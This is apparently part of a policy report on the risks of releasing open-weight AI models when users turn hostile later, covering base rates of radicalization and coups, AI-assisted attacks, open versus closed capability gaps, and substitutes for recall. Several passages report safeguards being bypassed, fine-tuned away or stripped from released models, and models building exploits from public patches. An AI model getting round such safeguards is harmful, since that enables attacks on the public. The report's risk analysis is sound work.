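The yoga school took about six years to become a group attempting mass murder, and another five to attack the subway. The sect as a whole wanted to kill before it knew how, but Tsuchiya was already a trained chemist when he joined, so he had the skill before the intent. The police had found chemical traces of sarin near an Aum compound in 1994 and were preparing a large raid when the sect struck. After the attack, they stopped the program by seizing the sect's laboratories and arresting its leaders.

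In September and October 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at the US Army's main biodefense laboratory for more than 20 years. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, so his guilt remains disputed.

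If the FBI was right, Ivins may have wanted to revive interest in the anthrax vaccine he had spent much of his career on. He belonged to no extremist movement, so researchers who count extremists would not have included him. In 2000 he had told a counselor about a plan to poison a young woman, and psychiatrists who later reviewed his records concluded that he should not have held a security clearance. The Army could have withdrawn his laboratory access at any time, but he kept it for years after the attacks.

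### Hackers after the invasion of Ukraine

Conti was a criminal group that broke into organizations' computers, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. On February 25, 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti announced its full support for the Russian government and threatened the critical infrastructure of Russia's enemies. It softened the statement within hours, but two days later a Ukrainian with access to Conti's systems began publishing about 60,000 internal messages. By the summer, Conti had stopped operating under that name. In September 2022, Google reported that some former members were attacking Ukrainian organizations and European aid groups.

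The war also drew in people who had never belonged to such a group. Two days after the invasion, Ukraine's digital minister called for volunteers to attack Russian websites, and his "IT Army" soon had around 300,000 followers on the messaging service Telegram. Pro-Russian volunteers attacked Western sites in turn. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, a Cambridge study of low-level hackers, found a sharp rise in attacks on Russia and Ukraine that largely faded within weeks.

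Russia's invasion of Ukraine was not a surprise, because the United States had warned of it publicly for months. But Conti could not take back its ransomware once the source code leaked. Within weeks, a group called NB65 had modified the code and used it against Russian companies.

### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in the 1980s. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered the program to end. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and his government wanted to escape its isolation. Workers had taken the bombs apart by mid-1991, but de Klerk did not disclose them until 1993. Few outsiders could have foreseen his decision, since South Africa had never admitted to having the weapons.

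Some critics suspect that de Klerk's government also wanted to keep the bombs from a future government led by the African National Congress. If so, it worried about what its successors might want and removed the capability before they took over.

International inspectors checked that South Africa had accounted for its nuclear material, but the country kept the uranium it had removed from its bombs, and the people who had worked on the program kept their knowledge. Engineers and businessmen who had supplied its enrichment plants later helped a smuggling network make equipment for Libya's secret nuclear program. Libya also moved in a peaceful direction, giving up that program in 2003.

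Such changes affect the estimate of risk, because the worked example assumed that a hostile group stays hostile. If each of 200 groups had a 0.1 percent chance of turning hostile in a year, and hostility lasted ten years on average, about two groups would be hostile at any one time. If hostility lasted one year on average, that number would fall to 0.2. But while South Africa could dismantle every bomb it had made, a state that turns peaceful can delete only its own copy of a model.

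### How often wars start and governments fall

Wars between states used to be rare, but Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), which presents the main dataset on armed conflict, reports that their number rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since the data begin in 1946. Conflicts involving at least one state also reached a record 65 in 2025, and 13 of them killed at least 1,000 people in battle that year.

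These figures include old wars that were still going on. *Alert 2026!* (2026), from the School for a Culture of Peace in Spain, added four new conflicts to its list in 2025, including those between India and Pakistan and between Thailand and Cambodia, and its total rose from 37 to 40. It defines armed conflict more narrowly. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and large scientific establishments, so this count includes some highly capable states.

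The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups from 1945 to early 2026, or nearly six a year, along with 408 failed attempts. Coups have been less frequent recently. ADF Magazine names nine African countries where soldiers have taken power since 2020, most recently Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025. Mali and Burkina Faso each had two coups in that period, and Myanmar had one in 2021, for a total of 12 in six years. At that rate of two a year, an average country has about a 1 percent chance of a coup each year.

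A list of coups would not include Iran's revolution. Another widely used dataset, by the political scientists Powell and Thyne, includes only attempts by soldiers or other state insiders. Between 2021 and 2025, rebels or mass protests also brought down governments in Afghanistan, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, Syria and Nepal, about one a year. Together with coups, there were roughly three irregular changes of government a year, which is an annual chance of about 1.5 percent for an average country.

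Most of these countries have no advanced weapons program. The states with nuclear weapons are a better comparison, though there are few of them. They have held these weapons for a combined total of about 500 years since 1945. In that time one of them, Pakistan, clearly had a successful coup, in 1999, while a coup in Moscow failed in 1991. Neither led to a nuclear attack. One successful coup in 500 years gives an estimated rate of 0.2 percent a year, but with so little data, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90 a year. That range is at least as wide as the one in the worked example.

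### Radicalization and technical skill

A person can turn hostile faster than most governments can. PIRUS, a University of Maryland database of American extremists, suggests that people took about 18 months on average to go from first contact with extremist ideas to extremist acts in 2005, and about 13 months in 2016. Researchers reconstruct these dates from court records and news reports, so they can easily miss an early private change of mind. Even so, someone with no extremist views when a model comes out could be ready to attack well before most users stop downloading it.

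The benign-intent argument depends on the assumption that skilled people rarely want to cause mass death. The sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog tested a similar assumption in *Engineers of Jihad*. Among violent Islamists from Muslim countries whose university subject they could establish, about 45 percent had studied engineering, several times the share expected from graduates in general. Far fewer had studied natural sciences.

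This is evidence against the idea that technical education by itself keeps people peaceful. It is much weaker evidence about the ability to cause mass death, since an engineering degree does not teach anyone to grow a virus. The sample also consists only of people who had become extremists. Even if nearly half of them were engineers, only a tiny share of engineers became extremists.

People who work with dangerous pathogens are closer to the actors who matter here. Roughly 10,000 people in the United States have held government approval for such work at any one time since vetting began in 2003. That comes to about 230,000 person-years, and none of these people is known to have carried out a biological attack. By a standard statistical rule, the chance that any one of them carries out an attack in a given year is probably below about 1 in 75,000. That limit is low for one person, but across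 10,000 people a rate just below it would still produce an attacker about once every eight years. The government also screens these people, whereas nobody screens the users of an open-weight model.

Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026) counted 45 terrorist attacks, including failed and foiled ones, and 486 terrorism arrests in the European Union in 2025. Lone actors or small cells were behind most attacks and plots. Jihadist attacks killed five people, according to World Border Security Congress' *When violence shapes identities in a larger pool of perpetrators* (2026). Europol's arrest figures do not measure how many suspects could have used advanced weapons, which is the number a developer would need most.

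### Why these rates do not fit directly into a risk model

The figures of 1.5 percent for governments and 1 in 75,000 for scientists can't simply be entered in the worked example. The government figure counts coups, and a coup is not a decision to cause mass harm. Iraq's Baath Party took power in a coup in 1968 and used chemical weapons in the 1980s, killing thousands of Kurds in Halabja in 1988, but most military governments have never done anything comparable. A new ruler may be hostile only to domestic opponents, or less aggressive than the last one.

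People with terrorist intent do not usually carry out mass attacks. The *Global Terrorism Index 2026* counted 2,944 attacks and 5,582 deaths worldwide in 2025, or about two deaths per attack. An analyst who treated every new extremist as a potential Aum Shinrikyo would greatly overestimate the risk of mass attacks.

The historical cases have the same problem, because they are famous for an actor turning hostile. The United States supplied research reactors to dozens of countries, most of which never tried to build a bomb. Thousands of microbiologists have had careers like Ivins's without harming anyone. The cases are better evidence of how long a change can take than of how often it happens. Iran's government changed about three years after the first F-14s arrived, and Ivins had worked with dangerous pathogens for about two decades before the anthrax letters. Conti took sides in a day. A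 developer who watches a model's users for a year after release would miss most changes of this kind.

Changes also cluster, so an average rate can be misleading. Noon Post, citing Powell and Thyne's data, reports an average of one successful coup a year worldwide in the decade before 2021, and five in 2021. If coups happened independently at the earlier rate, a year with five or more would occur about once in 270 years. Coups probably encourage one another, and neighboring countries often have the same economic and security problems. Africa in Fact's *Instability in Africa's coup belt* notes that the two decades before 2020 had been the quietest for African coups since independence, so even a long calm period did not mean that coups would stay rare.

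Wars also cluster in certain countries. Rustad (2026) found in *Conflict Trends* that the 65 conflicts of 2025 took place in only 35 countries, 19 of which had more than one. But different kinds of violence do not always rise together. In 2025, deaths from terrorism fell by 28 percent while the number of wars between states doubled.

A developer could still use the rates as a rough check. For states, anyone who assumes the yearly chance of an irregular change of government is far below 0.1 percent should explain why the countries in question are so much more stable than average. The developer should then consider separately how often such a change leads to grave hostility. The developer should also consider what would happen if one war turned a dozen capable states or groups hostile at once, which can't be estimated from averages of past years.

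### Attacks in which AI helped

Some attackers already use AI. Tech Against Terrorism, a group that studies how extremists use technology, keeps a list of public cases of terrorism and mass violence in which AI served as an operational assistant. By July 2026, the list contained more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026).

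In November 2025, a car explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi killed more than ten people. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that an Al Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. Indian investigators said that several suspects were doctors. According to the benign-intent argument, educated people like these, with careers to lose, should stay peaceful. ChatGPT is a closed service, so the case is not evidence that open weights made the attack possible. But the provider's control over the service did not prevent the attack either.

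Thomas Renard and two colleagues at ICCT, a counter-terrorism research center, made a separate count covering fewer countries. Their October 2026 paper, *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, identifies at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. It also cites interviews in which Boko Haram militants in Africa described using chatbots to make their explosives more powerful.

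The 70 deaths occurred in attacks where someone used AI, and many of the victims might have died anyway. To know how many, investigators would have to find out what each attacker asked, whether the answer was correct and new to the attacker, and what the attacker would have done with a search engine or an old manual instead. As chatbot use becomes ordinary, police will find it in more attackers' histories even if it makes no attack deadlier.

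The count is also a poor measure of changing intent. An attacker may have decided to kill long before using a chatbot, or a chatbot may have encouraged someone who was still hesitating. A list of attackers also omits people who asked similar questions and then did nothing, so nobody can calculate from it how often users turn violent.

The true number of cases could be higher, particularly for open-weight models, because police may never learn that an attacker ran one on a private computer. But none of the known cases has yet amounted to the mass attack that critics of open release fear most. Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, still treated the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind as a future event in October 2026.

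## Whether old weights still matter when intent changes

A government that turns hostile in 2031 may still have a model it downloaded in 2026. The old copy adds to the danger only if it can still help with an attack and the government has no equal or better model by then. If weights lose their value within a year, or if everyone can soon download something better, a developer has much less reason to worry about intentions that people form later.

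In the worked example with 200 groups, the chance that at least one group turned hostile while the weights still helped it was 25 percent if the danger halved every year and 76 percent if it halved every five years. Nobody has measured the halving time for any real model, but it is probably much shorter for cyberattacks than for biology.

### Cyberattacks and software patches

Once a software company fixes a flaw and its customers install the update, attacks that used the flaw stop working. Defenders can also run the same open model as the attackers and fix the flaws it finds. If they did this thoroughly, they would eventually fix all the flaws the model can find, and its weights would be of little use against up-to-date software.

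Many people install security updates late or never. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted British hospitals through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. A published fix can even help attackers, because they can use it to find the flaw while most users still have it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. The model turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between mid-September and late October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers also spent around $100,000 on similar attempts against Google's Chrome, but these failed.

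Mozilla has since fixed another flaw that the latest of those attacks needed. But Firefox now gets weekly updates, and a model like GLM-5.3 may be able to work out from any of them where to look next. Patching one flaw doesn't remove the ability to find others from the model's weights.

Besides patching, defenders use AI systems that detect intrusions and help contain them, as De Gregorio (2025) describes in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*. However, attackers can design malware to fool these systems, and false alarms can overwhelm the people who run them. Newer models should improve these defenses, which is a good reason to expect old weights to become less dangerous. GLM-5.3 would probably pose little danger to a bank that protects itself with a model from 2029, but it may still pose a serious danger to a small clinic running its software from 2026.

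### Why the danger lasts longer in biology

Defenses against disease take much longer to build and deliver. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in early December, almost 11 months later. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years. Making and giving billions of doses of COVID vaccines took more than another year.

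Biological knowledge also goes out of date slowly. A correct answer about how to grow a virus in 2026 will still be correct in 2036, when an attack on a 2026 browser will probably fail. Someone planning a biological attack might need only a few hundred answers, which cost very little to generate, so the need for expensive hardware would not delay them for long.

Protection can even decline. The United States stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, and most Americans born since then have no immunity. But some defenses could improve quickly. If governments made every DNA supplier screen its orders, the same weights would become less useful to an attacker within months, much as they do when a company patches its software.

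Slow defenses matter only if the weights offer dangerous help. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models from 2025 did not help beginners complete the core tasks. A developer could reasonably assume that a model that mainly helps with hacking will be dangerous only for a short time, but one that gives real help with biological weapons may stay dangerous for more than five years.

### How old weights become more useful

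A file of weights stays the same, but people learn to get more out of it. In September 2024, Alibaba published a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. A few months later, a team led by researchers at Stanford retrained it on 1,000 worked examples in 26 minutes, using 16 data-center chips. That training, plus a simple trick that made the model reason for longer, raised its score on a hard mathematics competition from about 27 to 57 percent. The reasoning in the examples came from a Google model released in December, so nobody could have done this when Alibaba published the weights.

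Further training has also made a model better at hacking. Z.ai writes in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, that it started from the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and made every improvement through later training. Scores on tests of exploiting software flaws more than doubled, and the company writes that this ability developed faster than it expected. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

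Few attackers have Z.ai's staff and computing power, but a hostile government might. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 to itself, such a government could have tried something similar with its copy of GLM-5.2. Outsiders' tests of GLM-5.2 in June and July could not have measured what such an attempt might achieve.

Better tools can have a similar effect. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on their Firefox research, partly to build a realistic test environment, before they could attack each new version for about $1,000. Someone who obtained a finished setup could skip most of that expense. Better software around the model might also fix some weaknesses that held gpt-oss-120b back in OpenAI's hacking tests, such as poor time management.

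Cheaper computing lets an attacker try more often. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Failed attempts could alert the owners of a real network, but they don't have that effect in AISI's simulation.

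Hardware is less of an obstacle than it was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI performance from no more than a year earlier. This trend comes mostly from newer, smaller models, so while it makes dangerous abilities cheaper, it also gives an attacker less reason to keep old weights.

### How far open models trail closed ones

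A hostile actor will usually prefer a newer model to an old copy. Closed providers can refuse to serve such an actor, so it can most easily count on the best open-weight model available at the time.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between open and closed models by counting the days from when a public closed model first reached a score to when the weights of an open model with the same score were released. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By December 3 no better open model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

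Open-weight models seem to trail closed models by more in cybersecurity than in general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months from January to May 2026, though CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and finds open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length that closed models can complete doubles about every 5.5 months, so they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

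| Published | Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
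| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability | About 3 months |

These figures show no clear trend. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, found that task length doubles faster for open models than for closed ones, about every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. As Raschka points out, closed companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger.

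*How far behind are open models?*, an online essay, points out that luck can bias such comparisons. The first model to pass a given score has often had a lucky result, so if testers try more closed models than open ones, a closed model is more likely to pass first by luck. The essay also notes that an analyst can find the age of the closed model that matches today's best open one, but a company deciding whether to publish its own best model can only guess how long others will take to match it. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the big jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

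### The Kimi K3 evaluation

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. The two most capable closed models completed the whole attack in six and seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 completed it in one.

Another test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The best American models achieved the most serious result in the test, the ability to run any code on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none. An average step count can therefore understate the gap between two models at the most dangerous part of the work.

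For an attacker, though, the gap may be smaller than it is in these scores. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which they did not need to do for Kimi K3. A criminal with an ordinary account would get less help from the American models than the testers did.

The gap also narrowed quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four weeks after Kimi K3 came out. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete attacks on software by itself, as Mythos Preview had been five months earlier. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but an outside security firm, Irregular, also found the model capable. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 complex attack scenarios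 at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

### Which weights adversaries have used

If hostile states always used the newest model, old weights would hardly matter. Two known cases suggest that they sometimes settle for less.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the military's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. Meta published models of that size in February and July 2023, so the one they used was 11 or 16 months old when their paper appeared in June 2024. The researchers retrained it on about 100,000 military dialogues to answer questions and help with intelligence work. They needed their own copy of the weights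 to do this, so Meta could not have stopped them by closing an account.

ChatBIT probably added little to China's military power. Its makers claimed that it beat models about 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not say how they had measured this or whether the military was using it. They could also have built it without Meta's model, because Alibaba had published Qwen models of similar size by September 2023. In October 2025 Reuters found a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek.

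In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware called LameHug and attributed it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a Russian military intelligence hacking group. LameHug sent requests to a Qwen coding model that Alibaba had published about eight months earlier, in November 2024. It reached the model through an online service run by Hugging Face, rather than running it on the hackers' own machines or the infected computers. Hugging Face could therefore have blocked the requests if it had recognized them.

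The Qwen model wrote routine commands while the malware was running. A programmer could have written similar commands in advance, so the hackers gained some flexibility and perhaps a better chance of avoiding detection, but no major new ability. Several analysts thought the group was experimenting.

In both cases, the company that made the model had already released a newer open one. Meta released Llama 3 two months before the ChatBIT paper, and Alibaba released Qwen3 about three months before Ukraine reported LameHug. The developers of these tools may have started work before the newer model came out, or found the older one good enough. A model can therefore remain useful to an adversary after better ones appear. But withholding only the older model would not have made much difference in either case.

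These are only two cases, and they may be untypical because of how they were discovered. The Chinese researchers published a paper, and LameHug contacted an outside service. A model that a government ran privately would be harder to discover. Neither country became hostile after the release, so the cases are evidence of which models adversaries choose, but not of what happens when a peaceful user becomes hostile.

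### The replacement argument

Developers can argue that withholding a model achieves little because someone else will soon publish an equally good one. Unlike an assessment of marginal risk, this replacement argument also relies on models that nobody has released yet.

GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model for hacking when Z.ai released it on June 16, 2026. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which was better at hacking, 41 days later. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, a hostile group would have had to wait about six weeks for a stronger model from another company.

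Suppose that a developer in the worked example withholds a model and a competitor publishes an equivalent one four months later. A group that turned hostile after that would have the competitor's model anyway, so withholding makes a difference only during those four months. The chance that at least one of the 200 groups turns hostile in that time is about 6 percent, compared with 44 percent over the whole period in which the weights remain useful, if the danger halves every two years. With a gap of seven months, the 6 percent would rise to about 11 percent.

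That calculation assumes the replacement is certain to come. If it has an 80 percent chance of coming after four months and otherwise never comes, the average rises to about 14 percent. Almost two-thirds of that comes from the 20 percent chance that no replacement appears. A developer who relies on this argument should therefore consider how likely others are to publish, as well as how soon.

New open-weight releases may become rarer if China adopts the export controls it has proposed or if American policy changes. If releases stopped, the last strong models published before then would remain the best that many hostile groups could get, so old copies would matter for longer.

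A newer model replaces an older one only if it is at least as good at the dangerous task. If other developers removed hacking data from training, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the removal worked well, attackers might keep using an older model even if it was worse at everything else.

### The first model at a new level

The replacement argument is weakest for the first open model that can do something dangerous. Nobody can download a substitute yet, and the developer can only predict that one will appear. Until one does, defenders may gain a great deal from a delay.

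Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. According to Fasano and colleagues, trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. This is Anthropic's own account, and flaws that have been found may still be unpatched on some systems. But if Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers could have started searching for the same flaws on the same day as defenders.

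In August, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability and used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough for a few urgent repairs, but not for hospitals and power companies to update all their systems. In biology, even a six-month delay would be shorter than the time it took to develop a COVID vaccine.

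The first release can also make the next one happen sooner. Other developers can study the model and train on its answers, and they may feel less responsible for publishing something similar. If a replacement would have taken a year without the first release but takes four months because of it, the first developer cannot cite the four-month gap as evidence that its release hardly mattered.

### When every developer relies on replacement

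Suppose ten developers each publish a model, four months apart, and each model is soon replaced by the next. Each developer can correctly say that its own release accounts for only about a 6 percent chance that a group turns hostile before the next model arrives. Over the whole 40 months, however, the chance that at least one of the 200 groups turns hostile while it can download a dangerous model is about 49 percent. If each model is also more capable than the one before, groups that turn hostile later could do more harm.

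If two companies publish equally dangerous models on the same day, each can say that its release added no danger because the other model was available anyway. Anyone who accepts both claims must conclude that neither release added any danger, even though the public had no such model the day before.

A single company may be right that it can't prevent the release of a dangerous model. Suppose that each of five developers has an independent 50 percent chance of publishing one in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 97 percent. A company that holds back alone gives up users and income but lowers that chance only to about 94 percent. The chance falls to zero only if all five hold back.

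The replacement argument is therefore much stronger for one developer than for a government that can set rules for several. Most of the leading open-weight developers are in China, so a Chinese restriction would remove many of the likely replacements. An American restriction would remove fewer, so American officials could more plausibly argue that hostile groups would get an equally good model from abroad.

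## What can stand in for recall

A developer can't take published weights back, but other measures may limit what a newly hostile user can do with them. The developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, and companies that rent out computers or sell DNA can refuse suspicious customers. A measure can replace recall only if it affects someone who had peaceful intentions when they downloaded the weights and turned hostile years later.

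The worked example with 200 groups gives a rough standard. Publishing the weights led to a 44 percent chance that at least one group would turn hostile while the weights still helped it. A closed provider that stopped half of those groups lowered the chance to 25 percent.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Language models get most of their knowledge from huge collections of text. Before training, a developer can remove documents on a dangerous subject, such as how to work with deadly viruses. The finished model then contains little knowledge of that subject, even if users strip away its safeguards.

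The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes a 2025 study the institute ran with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. They then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, roughly as much as 2,000 books. Filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting this retraining as defenses added after training, and the filtered models did about as well on other subjects. Anthropic found in a separate study that filtering reduced harmful abilities while preserving useful ones.

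The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training, according to Casper and colleagues, but it also removed many harmless documents. They conclude that filtering probably works best for removing material on a whole scientific field. It has worked less well for narrow topics and for general behavior such as toxic language. OpenAI's researchers found that filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. The difference is hard to explain because developers rarely publish how much they removed. A developer may also discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter failed, and then have to start again.

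A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. In the 2025 study, the models could use the missing material if it appeared in the prompt or came from a search tool. More capable models might also use harmless documents to work out some of what the filter removed, though researchers do not yet know how often this happens.

Filtering does affect people who change their minds later, because the same knowledge is missing from every copy. But the people most able to cause mass harm are also the most able to replace that knowledge. A virologist who turns hostile already knows much of what the developer removed, and a government laboratory may have enough unpublished research to retrain the model. If filtering made the weights useless to half of the 200 groups, it would lower the 44 percent to 25 percent, as much as the closed provider did, but the groups it stopped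 would mostly be the less skilled ones.

### The cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability

Moonshot tried to reduce a different danger. On October 24, 2026, it announced that it had limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. According to Constantin, removing hacking material from training lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Kimi K3, the previous model, had scored 33 percent.

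Without the cut, the new model would have gained 57.5 points over the old one. Moonshot's cut removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. It also doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent, but an attacker can often try again. If failures were independent, at least one of two attempts would succeed about 96 percent of the time. The model probably fails repeatedly at the same hard tasks, so the cut may still protect some difficult targets.

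Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Much of that training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and whatever worked is strengthened. If Maier is right, Moonshot probably removed some of this practice and left the underlying knowledge in place. An organization with enough computing power could try to supply the missing practice itself, and the 90.5 percent is evidence that the base model can support a higher score.

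Moonshot could have cut more, but that would probably have made the model less useful. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promotes major advances in coding, and a coding assistant must be able to recognize a security flaw to help fix it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

The cut will apply to every future user of those weights, whatever their intentions. But someone who turns hostile in 2027 will still have a much better hacking tool than the one Moonshot offered in July 2026.

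### Safeguards that resist modification

Researchers are also trying to build refusals so deeply into a model that nobody can train them out. The UK AI Security Institute reports that users can undo current safeguards of this kind in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining can defeat any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make that retraining too much trouble for most attackers.

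That helps only until somebody does the work of removing the safeguards and shares the result. In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models, including two that other people had modified to remove the safeguards and released for anyone to download. Those two models complied with 89 and 100 percent of its harmful requests.

Attackers also gain an advantage over time. A developer has to finish the safeguards before release and cannot repair them in other people's copies, while attackers can use any method invented afterwards. A safeguard that survives a month of expert testing in 2026 might not survive the methods of 2031. Resistant safeguards are therefore likely to be weaker against someone whose intentions change late than they were on the day of release.

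Research could lead to better substitutes for recall. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to try to remove their own safeguards before release and publish the results. It also thinks researchers should look for ways to make refusal inseparable from the abilities that make a model useful. No developer of open models has publicly shown that this is possible, and the work receives very little funding.

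### Staged release and vetted access

In a staged release, a developer can offer a model as a closed service first, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 is an example, although Anthropic still got past the model's safeguards easily. Moonshot waited 11 days between offering Kimi K3 as a service and publishing its weights, and about as long with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

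A developer that delays a release even briefly can learn a lot about what the model can do and which safeguards fail. But even with the longest realistic delay, it would learn almost nothing about what a laboratory or government will want in ten years.

In the worked example, a two-week delay lowers the 44 percent chance by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Any group that turns hostile during the delay can still download the weights when they are released, and nearly all changes of intent happen after that. Even a two-year delay lowers the chance only to about 39 percent, although the weights would be half as dangerous by then. A provider that kept the model closed and stopped half the hostile groups would lower the chance considerably more, because it could still act after each group turned hostile.

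If a model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can limit its most dangerous features to vetted customers and still cut them off later. Sending the weights to vetted organizations is riskier. In February 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA models only to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted the files online.

Recall would still be more realistic with fewer holders. If 50 organizations had copies and each had a 99.99 percent chance of deleting its copy on request, the chance that all of them would do so is 99.5 percent. With 100,000 holders, it would be about 1 in 22,000. The calculation gives every holder the same chance of deleting its copy, but an organization that has turned hostile is the least likely to do so.

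### Where export controls can reach

Once the weights are public, governments may still be able to control other things that a user needs. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that publication ends the developer's control, but export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is something many users depend on and few companies supply.

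Khawam begins with the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic was the chokepoint because it ran both models and could switch them off. Mayer Brown explains that the Commerce Department treated remote access to the models as a controlled "release". Officials could enforce this on one company, but nobody has the same control over a model that thousands of people run themselves.

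The weights file is a poor place to apply controls, both in practice and under American law. Export rules have long excluded much information and software already public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts that it exempted open weights because officials thought the benefits of publishing them "currently outweigh" the risks. That judgment was about conditions in January 2025, but the copies it allowed would outlast those conditions. The government never enforced the framework and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

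Free speech is another obstacle. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that American courts treat computer code as protected expression, which makes it hard for a government to forbid publication in advance. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build protections for speech into any licensing system. Even a lawful licensing system could only stop new weights from being published.

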